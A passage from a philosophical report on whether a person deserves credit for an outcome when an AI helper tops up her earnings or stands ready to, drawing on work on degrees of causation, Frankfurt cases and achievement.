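Nesov's claim is also narrower. He thinks a decision comes from the person even if the machine does everything else, not that it comes wholly from each of them. In one way, this is closer to Malebranche, whose God moves people's heads on the occasion of their decisions, than to Aquinas. It resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *local occasionalism*, which allows creatures some genuine causation and treats the rest as merely occasional. Aquinas's version implies that the chairs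 come wholly from the designer and wholly from the machine, while Nesov's implies only that the decision to make rocking chairs is still the designer's when the machine makes them.

### What the view implies for autonomy, control and responsibility

Nesov's version explains how someone could keep her autonomy while doing very little. If the earner decides what to make by her own values and judgement, she governs that part of her life, whether she or a machine builds the chairs. She would lose autonomy if the machine replaced her judgement, but not merely because it is better at carpentry or knows in advance what she will choose.

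The view supports a weaker claim about control. The earner's designs determine what the machine builds only while it cooperates, just as the fire in the furnace could burn only while God cooperated with it. Nesov accepts that a superintelligence might ignore people altogether, and compares this to an asteroid strike. So the earner can control what kind of chair a cooperating machine builds for her without having any control over whether it keeps cooperating.

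The view's main advantage for responsibility is that blame doesn't have to be divided. If the earner and the machine both knew that the chair would collapse, the person it injured can blame each of them fully. Praise is less straightforward. Freddoso quotes Saint Paul's statement that people are not entitled to credit of themselves, and that their only credit comes from God. A concurrentist can take this to mean that God deserves full credit for a good deed and that the person who did it does too, since her power to do it came from God. But it is at least as natural to read Paul as saying that she should claim no credit for herself.

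## Whether contributions can be divided into shares

Unlike the two-source view, the contribution view depends on the idea that an outcome can be divided between the person and her helper. Kaiserman's probabilities, Braham and van Hees's critical selections and the Shapley value divide outcomes in different ways, but they all assume that one cause can contribute more than another. Some philosophers deny this, and their main argument compares two murders.

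### Two assassins and one victim

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein describes two assassins who set out, unaware of each other, to kill the same man. Both shoot, and he dies. If he is an ordinary victim, one bullet is enough to kill him, so his death is overdetermined. If he is a hardy victim, it takes two, so the assassins jointly cause his death. Neither knows how hardy he is.

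Under a principle Bernstein calls Proportionality, people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they actually contributed to it. If the ordinary victim's killers and the hardy victim's killers contributed different amounts, then the victim's constitution affects how much blame each assassin deserves. We might instead say the assassins are equally to blame whichever victim they face, because they intend and do the same things, but Bernstein thinks this ignores how things turned out.

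Bernstein calls this *proportionality luck*. In another example, Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $300 each and two owe him $500 each, but nobody pays, and he becomes homeless. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible than the others. But if one of them and one who owed $300 had paid, Joe could have paid his rent, and the other two would not have been responsible for any homelessness.

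With the assassins, it is unclear whether each of the ordinary victim's killers or each of the hardy victim's killers contributed more. If causing a death means producing it, for instance by transferring energy to the victim, the ordinary victim's killers each contributed more, because each did everything it takes to kill him, while each of the hardy victim's killers did only part of it. If causing a death means that the death depends on what one does, the hardy victim's killers each contributed more, because either could have saved him by not shooting. Bernstein supports this second reading with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at some children. Four press and one refuses, and the one who refuses seems to have saved the children single-handedly.

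Bernstein concludes that it is indeterminate which kind of causation Proportionality is about. Neither kind fits all our judgements. Suppose a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician gains access to the controls and launches it. The scientist transferred far more energy to the weapon, but the politician seems more responsible. The launch depended on both, so a simple test of dependence cannot rank them. But the politician meant harm, as Bernstein admits, so our reaction may have little to do with causation.

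For a similar comparison, suppose the AI gives the earner a flat $1,000,000 and she earns another $1,000,000. Either the gift or her wages alone would have made her a millionaire. In the original case, her wages alone were not quite enough, but given the $250 gift, she needed them. She earns only $250 more in the new case. If we go by production, she contributed slightly more to becoming a millionaire when the AI gave her the flat gift, but if we go by dependence, she contributed far more when it gave her $250.

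### Sartorio's case against degrees

*Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio's summary of *More of a Cause?*, uses a puzzle of this kind to argue that no cause contributes more than another. As Demirtas presents it, the argument starts with some easy comparisons.

Suppose a lone gunman's bullet kills someone. Now suppose instead that a bird collides with the bullet, slowing it, and also dislodges a boulder. Neither the slowed bullet nor the boulder would be fatal on its own, but together they kill the victim. The gunman seems to have contributed less in the second case. This suggests the *sufficiency criterion*, on which a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being sufficient for its effect.

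Suppose there is no bird, but a crowd of other people shoot at the same moment, and any one of their bullets would have been fatal. Again, the gunman seems to have contributed less than he did alone, because the victim would have died even if he hadn't fired. This suggests the *necessity criterion*, on which a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being necessary.

The sufficiency and necessity criteria conflict when we compare the bird case with the crowd case. The gunman's bullet is necessary but not sufficient for the death in the bird case, and sufficient but far from necessary in the crowd case. He therefore contributed more in the crowd case by the sufficiency criterion, but more in the bird case by the necessity criterion. Sartorio has no clear intuition about which is correct.

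Sartorio argues that if causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways of measuring them. These measures would sometimes conflict, and no principle would settle which to accept. Sartorio finds this unacceptable and concludes that contributions do not come in degrees. On this view, to be a cause is just to make some contribution, along with the other causes.

The criteria can also conflict over two causes of one effect. Suppose a cook makes a dish with black beans and cilantro. Any beans would have done, but no other herb would have given the dish its taste. Sartorio says the beans contribute more by the sufficiency criterion, because there is more of them, and the cilantro contributes more by the necessity criterion. The example applies the sufficiency criterion a little loosely, since no quantity of beans would make this dish without the cilantro. But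 it makes asking which ingredient contributed more look pointless.

Sartorio is mainly interested in the ethics of war, where some theorists think it is wrong to attack civilians because civilians contribute too little to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, nobody can distinguish civilians from soldiers on causal grounds alone. Nor could anyone say that the earner's causal contribution to becoming a millionaire was greater than the AI's.

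### Defending degrees

Demirtas replies that a conflict between two accounts of something does not show that the thing is an illusion. Utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. Demirtas adds that giving up degrees of causation would be a loss, since historians reasonably ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism.

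This shows that causation could come in degrees even though the criteria conflict. But Demirtas deliberately doesn't defend any particular measure, which makes this less helpful to someone who wants to measure self-direction. Demirtas also points out that even if causation comes in degrees, responsibility may not be proportionate to them. If ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber, all trying as hard as they can, one who is slightly stronger may contribute more, but it doesn't follow that she deserves more praise. Similarly, even if the earner contributed more than the AI, it doesn't follow that she directed the result.

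*It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (Goh 2023) challenges Sartorio's claim to have explained away most of that appearance. Suppose Clement drinks a light beer and some moonshine and becomes drunk. It seems sensible to say the moonshine was more of a cause than the beer. Both criteria presumably give this result, because the moonshine could have made him drunk without the beer, but the beer could not have made him drunk without the moonshine.

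According to Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, Goh also defends an "incommensurable" approach to degrees. On a natural version of this approach, necessity and sufficiency would have no common scale, so some pairs of causes could be ranked and others could not. This would be useful for measuring self-direction because we would know which causes not to compare. For example, we could rank the moonshine above the beer without having to rank the beans against the cilantro.

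### Choosing a criterion by its purpose

Other defenders of degrees of causation choose between the necessity and sufficiency criteria by asking what graded causation is for. If we want it for assigning responsibility, there is reason to prefer the sufficiency criterion. Suppose it takes ten units of a chemical to kill the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units while another dumps one. Both companies' actions were necessary, so they score equally on the necessity criterion, but the company that dumped nine units seems more responsible.

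Suppose instead that three companies each dump ten units. The necessity criterion gives each company a lower score than if there had been only two, because each is further from being necessary. But a polluter should not be able to reduce its responsibility by inviting others to pollute. Kaiserman calls the underlying mistake the "pie fallacy", the assumption that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out.

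By the sufficiency criterion, each of the ordinary victim's killers contributed more than each of the hardy victim's killers. Its supporters can still explain why we might blame the hardy victim's killers more. Either of them could have prevented the death, and perhaps they deserve extra blame for not doing so. On this account, it can be clear who contributed more even if it is unclear who is more to blame.

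Some people will think that extra participants do make a difference. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button that would have been enough to kill the victim, and reports that many people think each assassin is less responsible because there are so many. Defenders of the sufficiency criterion can answer that wrongdoing seems more excusable when it is normal. That plausibly explains how we feel about ordinary pollution, but it is a less plausible explanation of how we feel about the assassins.

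The sufficiency criterion gives the earner a score, not a share. If two assassins each fire a bullet sufficient to kill, each gets the maximum score, so their scores add up to 200%. Kaiserman gets shares that add up to 100% only by dividing each score by the total. Without that step, the earner's figure would have stayed at 90% when she became a more dependable worker, instead of falling to 50%. The contribution view might therefore work better without shares, measuring only how close each agent came to being sufficient for the outcome.

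Even so, the best criterion for assigning blame may not be the best one for measuring self-direction. Sufficiency is the natural test of whether the earner could have reached the million on her own, while necessity is the natural test of whether she was steering. The two speakers in *Free to Optimize* have roughly these two concerns, so choosing a criterion by its purpose does not settle their dispute.

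Beebee and Kaiserman note that potential back-ups also affect how much a cause contributes. If the AI's policy is held fixed, the earner's wages would count as fully sufficient for the million, but so would a year without work.

### Whether the criteria can be combined

Baron and colleagues think we can do without degrees of causation. They imagine three bullies. The ringleader will bully a child unprompted, the second bully joins in only if the ringleader goads him, and the third joins in only if one of the others does. If we call the ringleader more of a cause of the bullying because he came closest to being necessary for it, we can blame him most for that reason directly, without appealing to degrees of causation, which they call "cutting out the middleman".

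Someone who wants to measure self-direction could accept this without losing much. She could report how close the earner's work came to being sufficient for the outcome and, separately, how close it came to being necessary, without calling either figure the degree of causation.

It is harder to combine the criteria into an overall ranking. Baron and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. They treat each criterion like a voter who ranks the causes, and require the method of combining the rankings to meet four conditions:

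- It can handle any combination of rankings.
- If every criterion ranks one cause above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two causes does not depend on how either compares with a third.
- No single criterion always determines the result.

Arrow proved that, with at least three options to rank, no method can meet all four conditions and always produce a complete and consistent ranking. Baron and colleagues find the conditions plausible for causes, so they think the best response is to accept that some causes cannot be ranked against each other. They conclude that causation does not come in the kind of degrees needed for assigning responsibility, since that would require a complete ranking.

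Arrow's theorem does not rule out a ranking when there are only two causes, such as a person's work and her helper's. It also assumes that each criterion only ranks the causes. If the criteria scored them on a common scale, we could average the scores. Suppose one cause scores 0.9 for necessity and 0.3 for sufficiency, while another scores 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the first cause ranks higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. If sufficiency has 70% of the weight, the second ranks higher, by 0.62 to 0.48. But nothing about the causes determines which weights to use, so this brings back Sartorio's problem. Baron and colleagues are probably right that some causes cannot be ranked, but the lack of principled weights is a better reason for thinking so than Arrow's theorem.

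Illari and colleagues (2026) reply that a measure of causation can be useful without being the only correct one. After an episode of low blood sugar, someone with diabetes may want to know how much her insulin, her breakfast and the previous day's exercise contributed, so that she can prevent another. Similarly, nutrition researchers disagree about how to score a diet but agree that poor diets cause disease. However, Illari and colleagues accept that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

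Their defence would help the earner if she wanted to rely less on the AI next year. She could find out how much money it gave her and how likely she would have been to reach the million alone, and use both figures to plan. It would help her less if she wanted to know whether last year's million was her own doing, because the two figures could support different answers.

### Parfit's rescue missions

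In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit criticises the *share-of-the-total view* for a different reason. On this view, when several people produce a benefit together, each person produces her share of the total benefit.

In Parfit's example, rising floodwater has trapped a hundred miners. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself, and a fifth person would take her place on the platform. Her share of the miners' rescue would be 100 ÷ 4, or 25 lives, which is more than ten, so the share-of-the-total view implies that she should join. But if she goes elsewhere, 110 people will live instead of 100.

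The view can also be wrong in the opposite way. Suppose there is no fifth person, and the woman could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the joint rescue is still only twenty-five, so the view implies that she should go elsewhere. But if she does, the hundred people will die and only fifty will be saved.

Parfit concludes that she should compare what would happen if she did and didn't join. This supports using the dependence function to decide what to do. Suppose the earner is raising money for a hospital, and the AI will top up whatever she has raised by December to $1,000,000. If she cares only about how much the hospital gets, and could not raise more than $1,000,000 herself, she might as well spend the year doing something else worthwhile, even if staying would give her a 99.975% share.

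Parfit also discusses two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit thinks that neither act harms the victim on its own, but that both people act wrongly because together they harm him. This account does not require us to work out anyone's share of the death.

These arguments are about what people ought to do, and they do not settle who brought about an outcome. If the woman joins the miners' rescue when the fifth person could have taken her place, she makes a mistake, but she still helps to raise the lift. The miners have as much reason to thank her as the other three. If she goes elsewhere, she does the right thing but has no part in raising it. So her share could still reasonably describe what she did, even though it was a bad guide to what she should do. But it would be odd to say that she saved 25 of the miners, since there are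 no particular 25 whom she saved.

### What can still be compared

Neither Sartorio's argument nor Parfit's gives us a reason to doubt that the earner made 99.975% of the dollars in her final balance. Percentages are much harder to justify for the single event of reaching a million. One cause may still rank above another if it does at least as well on both criteria and better on one. When the AI has paid $250, the wages and the gift are both necessary, but the wages come closer to being sufficient, so we can say the wages contributed more, even if there is no fact about how much more. If the criteria conflict, as they do for the beans and the cilantro, there may be no ranking.

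We could instead compare the earner's work with the AI's policy of topping up her income. The policy was sufficient for her to have a million dollars, since the AI would have paid whatever was missing. It was also necessary, since she would otherwise have had only $999,750. Her work was neither necessary nor sufficient, so the AI ranks first on both criteria. The two criteria give the same ranking in each comparison, but they don't determine whether to compare her work with the $250 or with the policy.

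## Helpers who stand by and never act

Suppose the earner makes the whole $1,000,000 herself, so the AI, which would have covered any shortfall, pays nothing. On the contribution view, the million is entirely her own doing. On the dependence view, if we let the AI's payment vary with her earnings, it isn't her doing at all, because she would have had a million however little she earned.

The dependence view looks wrong here, because if the father never touches the bicycle, his daughter rides it to the end of the street by herself. But someone who holds the view could say that we are praising her pedalling rather than crediting her with the safe arrival. Philosophers have tested the issue most thoroughly in work on moral responsibility, using examples in which the backup has worse intentions than the father.

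### Jones and Black

According to the *principle of alternative possibilities*, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have acted differently. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) observed that hardly anyone had questioned this principle and argued that it is false.

Frankfurt suspects that the principle gets some of its appeal from the idea that coercion excuses people. He imagines that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so stubborn that no threat would have moved him, he is as responsible as he would have been without it. If he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible. In a third case, Jones is reasonable and would have given in to the threat, but he acts only on the decision he had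 already made. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is fully responsible, even though the threat would have made him do the same thing anyway.

One could object that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black is an excellent judge of what people will decide, and he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make sure that Jones decides on and does what Black wants. He might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers choose any method they think would leave Jones without an alternative. In fact, Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

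Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems exactly as responsible as he would be if Black were absent. Frankfurt explains that Black's readiness to intervene had nothing to do with why Jones acted. Without Black, Jones would still have done the same thing for the same reasons. If a fact doesn't help explain what someone did, Frankfurt sees no point in giving it weight when we judge that person.

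Frankfurt would replace the principle with a weaker one, on which a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt also notes that a machine programmed to do what Black does would serve just as well, so the example fits the earner's AI with little change.

### Whether Jones has an alternative after all

Ordinary judgements give the principle some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) mentions people with kleptomania, people acting under hypnosis, and criminals whose behaviour resulted from a brain tumour. We are less inclined to blame them when we think they could not have acted differently. But such people may also lack other capacities, which might be what excuses them. Jones is a better test because he lacks only an alternative. Storrs-Fox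 (2025) argues that the reasons for accepting the principle are weak even if arguments like Frankfurt's fail.

Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones does have a very small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes this as the "flicker of freedom" response. Black can't intervene at the right time unless he detects an early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and whether that sign occurs is up to Jones. Frankfurt himself grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black.

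John Martin Fischer, who named these alternatives, thinks they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. In Frankfurt's version, the sign is a facial twitch that has always come before one of Jones's two possible decisions and never before the other. If the alternative is that Jones twitches and Black then takes over, Jones neither refrains from anything nor decides to. It is hard to see how the power to twitch could make someone blameworthy for a murder. Fischer's reply is weaker if the sign is something Jones does on purpose, such as starting to reconsider, because someone who reconsiders a murder has done something to his credit. So Frankfurt's case works best when the sign is involuntary.

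However, if the sign is involuntary, there is a second defence, and David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet have each given a version of it. It is a dilemma about how Black knows what Jones will do. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, something determined that decision before he made it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign is only good evidence of his decision, Jones could still have decided differently after giving it, so he had a real alternative. Either way, the case doesn't show someone who is responsible without having an alternative.

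Frankfurt partly anticipated this. He points out that reaching a decision takes time, and that its earlier phases can cause the later ones without themselves being determined, which limits how much determinism his example needs. But if Jones could have affected the earlier phases, he again has a flicker of freedom, and if he could not, Frankfurt's critics will say that the decision was already outside Jones's control.

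Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, argues that Ginet begs the question. Ginet makes Jones's responsibility depend on three conditions, one of which is that Jones could have prevented the sign. That condition requires an alternative, which Frankfurt says responsibility doesn't need. This objection is fair if Ginet is trying to prove the principle that responsibility requires alternatives. But if he only wants to show that Frankfurt hasn't refuted it, he can reasonably ask for a case that doesn't assume the principle is false.

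Other philosophers have looked for a case that involves no prediction. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) develops an example meant to be immune to Widerker's and Kane's objections. A manipulator starts a process in a man's brain that will make him decide to steal a car at a certain moment, unless he decides at that moment to steal it on his own. The process doesn't depend on any earlier sign of what he will decide. The man does decide on his own, which pre-empts the process. Nothing determined his decision, but he could not have avoided deciding to steal the car. The example escapes the dilemma if the manipulator's process and the man's own deliberation can run in one brain without interfering until the last instant, which is hard to be sure of.

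*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility, but holds that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's stories has fallen for a bad argument. One might suspect, for example, that Black's unused power doesn't take away Jones's ability, just as a pianist can still play while somebody stands beside her waiting to slam the lid.

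The two sides disagree about whether an idle helper removes a person's alternatives, but they can agree that his mere presence is no excuse. Defenders of the principle say either that Jones was never responsible, because something determined his decision, or that he still had an alternative. Black doesn't make him less responsible on either account. From the other side, Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can still accept Frankfurt's claim that responsibility need not require control. If determinism excuses Jones, it excuses him whether or not Black is there.

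### From what Jones did to what happened

This report is mainly about outcomes, though, and an idle helper might matter more for outcomes than for actions. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1978 that even if Frankfurt is right about actions, a person is responsible for a result only if she could have prevented it. He stated this as two *principles of possible prevention*, one for particular events and one for states of affairs.

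We distinguish particular events more finely than states of affairs. A particular event could not have had different causes, so if lightning had started last night's fire instead of a cigarette, it would have been a different fire. A state of affairs, such as the barn being in ruins, is the same whatever caused it.

In van Inwagen's example, Gunnar shoots Ridley for his own reasons. If Gunnar had changed his mind, Cosser would have manipulated his brain to restore the intention. Gunnar could have prevented the particular killing that took place, because a killing that resulted from Cosser's manipulation would have been a different event. He can therefore be responsible for that killing under the principle for events. But he could not have prevented Ridley's children from becoming orphans, so he isn't responsible for that under the principle for states of affairs.

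This would mean that the earner with the idle AI can be responsible for earning a million dollars but not for having a million dollars. That result would agree with the contribution view about the earning and with the dependence view about the having.

Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, rejects the half about states of affairs. He imagines two assassins who know nothing of each other and shoot a mayor at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have been fatal, so neither assassin could have prevented the mayor's death. If that means neither is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, then nobody is, which Fischer finds highly implausible. He also thinks that if an assassin is responsible for this fact when a second bullet struck, he must be responsible for it when the second assassin merely stood ready to shoot.

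Van Inwagen could reply that both assassins are still to blame for killing the mayor, which makes the result less shocking than it sounds. But it would be strange to tell Ridley's children that Gunnar is to blame for shooting their father but nobody is to blame for their being orphans.

Fischer also tries to explain why people find the principle attractive. He distinguishes the fact that the mayor is dead from the fact that the mayor had to die one way or another. Sam, the assassin with a backup, is responsible for the mayor's death but did nothing to make it inevitable. Fischer admits that the distinction is delicate and that he has no conclusive argument for it, but it fits the earner's case well. She is responsible for having a million dollars, and the AI is responsible for the fact that she would have had a million anyway.

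### Leaving the backup out

Being unable to prevent a result does sometimes excuse a person. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) describes Joan, who knows that Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it to a less populous part of the city, but she can't make it miss the city. If she deflects it, she is responsible for which part it hits, but surely not for the fact that it hits Washington.

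They compare Joan with Sam, who plans to murder the mayor because he dislikes the town's progressive taxes. Sam's friend Jack, afraid that Sam might waver, has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would make him go through with it. Sam never wavers, and the device only monitors him. Neither Joan nor Sam could have prevented the result, yet Sam is responsible for the mayor's death. We therefore can't decide these cases just by asking whether the result was avoidable. Nor is it enough to ask whether the person knowingly did something that helps to explain the result, because Joan's deflection helps to explain the bombing about as well as Sam's shot explains the death.

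Fischer and Ravizza instead ask whether the result came from a *responsive sequence*, which has two stages. The first leads to the person's action, and the second leads from the action to the result. The sequence is responsive if there is some other action for which both of these hold:

- In some possible situation in which she has a reason to take that other action, the same kind of decision-making leads her to take it.
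- If she took it, and the same kind of process followed, the result would not come about, provided that we leave out any *triggering event* that didn't actually occur.

A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to the result. If Jack's device had stimulated Sam's brain, that would have been a triggering event, but it never happened, so the test excludes it. With that event excluded, the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired. Elizabeth's launch did happen, so the test includes it, and the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does.

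In *Responsibility for Consequences* (2012), Fischer later called what Sam has *guidance control*. He distinguishes it from *regulative control*, which also includes the power to bring about something else. His example is a learner driving a car with dual controls. She turns right, but if she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have turned the car right himself. She has guidance control of the car but not regulative control. The dependence view concerns regulative control, which an idle helper can remove while leaving guidance control intact.

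In *My Way Precis*, Fischer says he wants an account on which our standing as responsible agents doesn't depend on what theoretical physicists discover. An account is similarly attractive if it doesn't make that standing depend on whether an undiscovered helper is waiting somewhere.

We can apply the test to the earner's having at least $1,000,000. When the AI stands by and pays nothing, the test leaves out the payments it would have made. Without them, she would have fallen short if she had not worked, so she has guidance control. When the AI pays a flat $1,000,000, the test includes that payment because it actually occurs. Her position is then like Joan's, because she has a million whatever she does. She guides only how far above a million she ends up.

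The test is harder to apply when the AI waits until December and then pays the missing $250. If the relevant kind of process is "the AI makes up whatever is missing", the AI would have paid more if she had earned less, so the sequence isn't responsive. If a larger payment would count as a new triggering event, we leave it out, and the sequence is responsive. Fischer and Ravizza concede that they have no exact theory of what makes two processes the same kind, but they expect their account to be vague only where our judgements are vague too. They may be right, but the test still gives less guidance about a helper who does a little than about one who does nothing.

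The rule about triggering events also has an awkward consequence for failures to act. *Responsibility Control Omissions* extends guidance control to omissions, and one of van Inwagen's examples shows why this is difficult. A man is supposed to take medicine to a plague-stricken village on the last boat upriver, but he gets drunk and misses it. The boat soon hits a rock and sinks, so the villagers would have died even if he had been on board. Fischer agrees with van Inwagen that the man isn't responsible for the villagers not getting the medicine. But in Fischer's variation, the boat arrives safely without him, and an intervener would have made him get drunk if he had been going to stay sober. Fischer thinks he is then responsible for the deaths, because the intervener never acts.

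Suppose the boat clears the rock only because the man isn't aboard. His extra weight would have made it float slightly lower, hit the rock and sink. The collision never happens, so the test seems to leave it out and make him responsible for the deaths. But he couldn't have saved the villagers either here or in van Inwagen's version, and it would be odd to blame him for their deaths in only one of the two cases. The kind of obstacle apparently matters, not only whether it takes effect. Jack and Black would have acted on the person's will, whereas the rock would have stopped him after he had chosen well.

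The earner's AI falls between these. It would never have changed her mind and, like the rock, would have acted only after she had chosen. But the rock would have blocked the man's effort, while the AI would have made up for her lack of effort. She did everything it takes to earn a million dollars, whereas the man did nothing towards saving anyone, and that is a good reason to ignore the AI's unused policy when we ask what she brought about.

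### Counting the changes

Fischer and Ravizza's test gives a yes or a no. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If an act was a cause of an outcome, they ask how many changes to the circumstances it would take before the outcome depended on that act. Call the smallest such number *k*:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

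An act that wasn't a cause scores 0. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the measure with eleven voters choosing between two candidates. If the vote is 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If it is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

With Black in the background, the outcome would depend on Jones only after one change, disabling Black, so *k* is 1 and Jones scores 1/2. He would score 1/3 with two independent backups and 1/10 with nine. If the score measured moral responsibility, a murderer could reduce his guilt by recruiting people to stand by in case he failed.

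Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, separate from the degree of responsibility. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she believed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Jones has no idea that Black exists, he expects the outcome to depend entirely on his act, so his degree of blame is 1. If he thinks there is an even chance of a backup, it is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75.

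The measure gives the same verdict as Frankfurt when Jones is ignorant, but for a different reason. Frankfurt's reasonable man knew the threat was irresistible but ignored it because he had his own reasons. Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, and that seems right, but the measure would reduce his blame simply because he knew about the threat.

We also have some choice in what to count as a change. Black actually did nothing. If we imagine Jones choosing differently while Black still does nothing, we have arguably not changed the circumstances, in which case *k* is 0 and Jones scores 1. Fischer and Ravizza's test does much the same when it leaves out triggering events that never occurred. The figure of 1/2 comes from treating Black's readiness to intervene as part of the circumstances and then removing it.

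The earner's score depends on the same choice. If we must switch off the AI's policy before the million depends on her work, she scores 1/2 whether the AI pays nothing or $250. If we hold the actual payment fixed, she scores 1 in both cases. So the measure is useful for showing how far an outcome was from depending on someone, but it doesn't distinguish a helper who acted from one who didn't, which seems to matter a great deal for credit.

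### The archer, the thermometer and the idle helper

The philosopher Ernest Sosa explains credit for success with the example of an archer. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer's arrow is on course until one gust blows it aside and a second blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target by luck.

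Suppose the day is calm, but a helper stands beside the range with a powerful fan, ready to push the arrow back on course if the wind rises. She never needs to use it. The arrow would have hit even in a gale, so the hit was more secure than the archer's skill alone could have made it. But it hit because the archer shot well, and the shot is still apt. If a gust had come and the helper had corrected the arrow, the archer would deserve credit for a fine release but at most partial credit for the hit.

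Duncan Pritchard's example of Temp suggests that help takes away credit for some reason other than making success too safe. Temp forms beliefs about his room's temperature by looking at a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken and its reading wanders at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper makes sure the room is at the temperature it shows. Temp's beliefs are therefore always true, yet Pritchard denies that he knows the temperature. The helper makes the room fit Temp's beliefs, whereas someone who knows the temperature has a belief that fits the room.

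The helpers ensure that neither the archer nor Temp is in any danger of failing. But only the archer gets credit for succeeding, because her success is due to her skill and Temp's is due to his helper.

Suppose an investor picks shares by a worthless theory, and a hidden machine moves the market so that whatever she buys goes up. Her fortune depends on her choices, since she would have stayed poor if she had bought nothing and become twice as rich if she had bought twice as much. Still, she deserves no more credit for her success than Temp does for his. So an active helper can remove someone's credit for an outcome that still depends on her choices, and an idle helper can remove the dependence without affecting the credit. This is strong evidence that the dependence view is not an account of credit, whatever its merits as an account of control.

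The contribution view does better, but the investor is a problem for it too, because every purchase was hers. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) suggests what the view is missing. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process through which a person competently brings about some product. Competence requires the person to understand, at least roughly, how their actions produce the result. Temp meets neither condition, since glancing at a wall isn't difficult and he is wrong about why his beliefs turn out true. The investor might have worked extremely hard on her theory, but she is mistaken about how her purchases make money.

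The earner whose AI stands by meets both conditions, assuming that making a million dollars is difficult for her. Bradford takes difficulty to be a matter of effort, and an unused policy does none of the work. If the earner knows about the policy, she may worry less and be tempted to stop. But if she carries on, the year's work takes as much effort as it would have without the AI.

A remaining question is how much active help a person can receive and still get credit. In bench-press competitions, spotters stand ready to catch the bar, and a lift doesn't count if one of them touches the bar before the lift is over, even if the lifter supplied 99% of the force. This strict rule makes sense because the contest is meant to test whether she can lift the weight alone. We are more lenient about most other things. For example, a novelist still gets credit for her book after an editor fixes a clumsy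 paragraph.

By the stricter standard, the earner didn't make a million dollars, because of the original $250 gift. By the more lenient one, she made nearly all of it and deserves nearly all the credit. But by either standard, the AI gets the credit for her total coming to exactly $1,000,000.

### Responsibility for what she could not have prevented

These cases suggest that a person can be responsible for an outcome after she has lost the power to prevent it, as long as she brings it about for her own reasons and by her own competent efforts. But van Inwagen still has an argument against extending this to someone who could never have acted differently at all. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, puts it roughly as follows:

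1. If something bad is a person's fault, there is something she should have done and didn't do.
2. If she should have done it, then "You should do it" would have been the right answer had she asked for advice.
3. That answer is right only if she was able to do it.

It follows that a person is at fault for something only if she could have acted otherwise at some point, which may be well before the harm. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who goes to the wrong address because he has taken so much methamphetamine that he can't remember the right one. By then he can't do any better, but he could have avoided taking the drug.

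The argument doesn't use the principle of alternative possibilities, so refuting that principle doesn't refute the argument. Van Inwagen tests the argument on the case of Henry, who has promised to feed his cat but goes to stay with the President instead, and the cat starves. In a second version, a neurosurgeon called Nellie would have reversed Henry's decision if he had decided to stay at home, but she never has to act because he decides to go. Van Inwagen thinks "Stay at home and feed the cat" is then no longer the right advice, because Nellie makes it impossible for Henry to follow.

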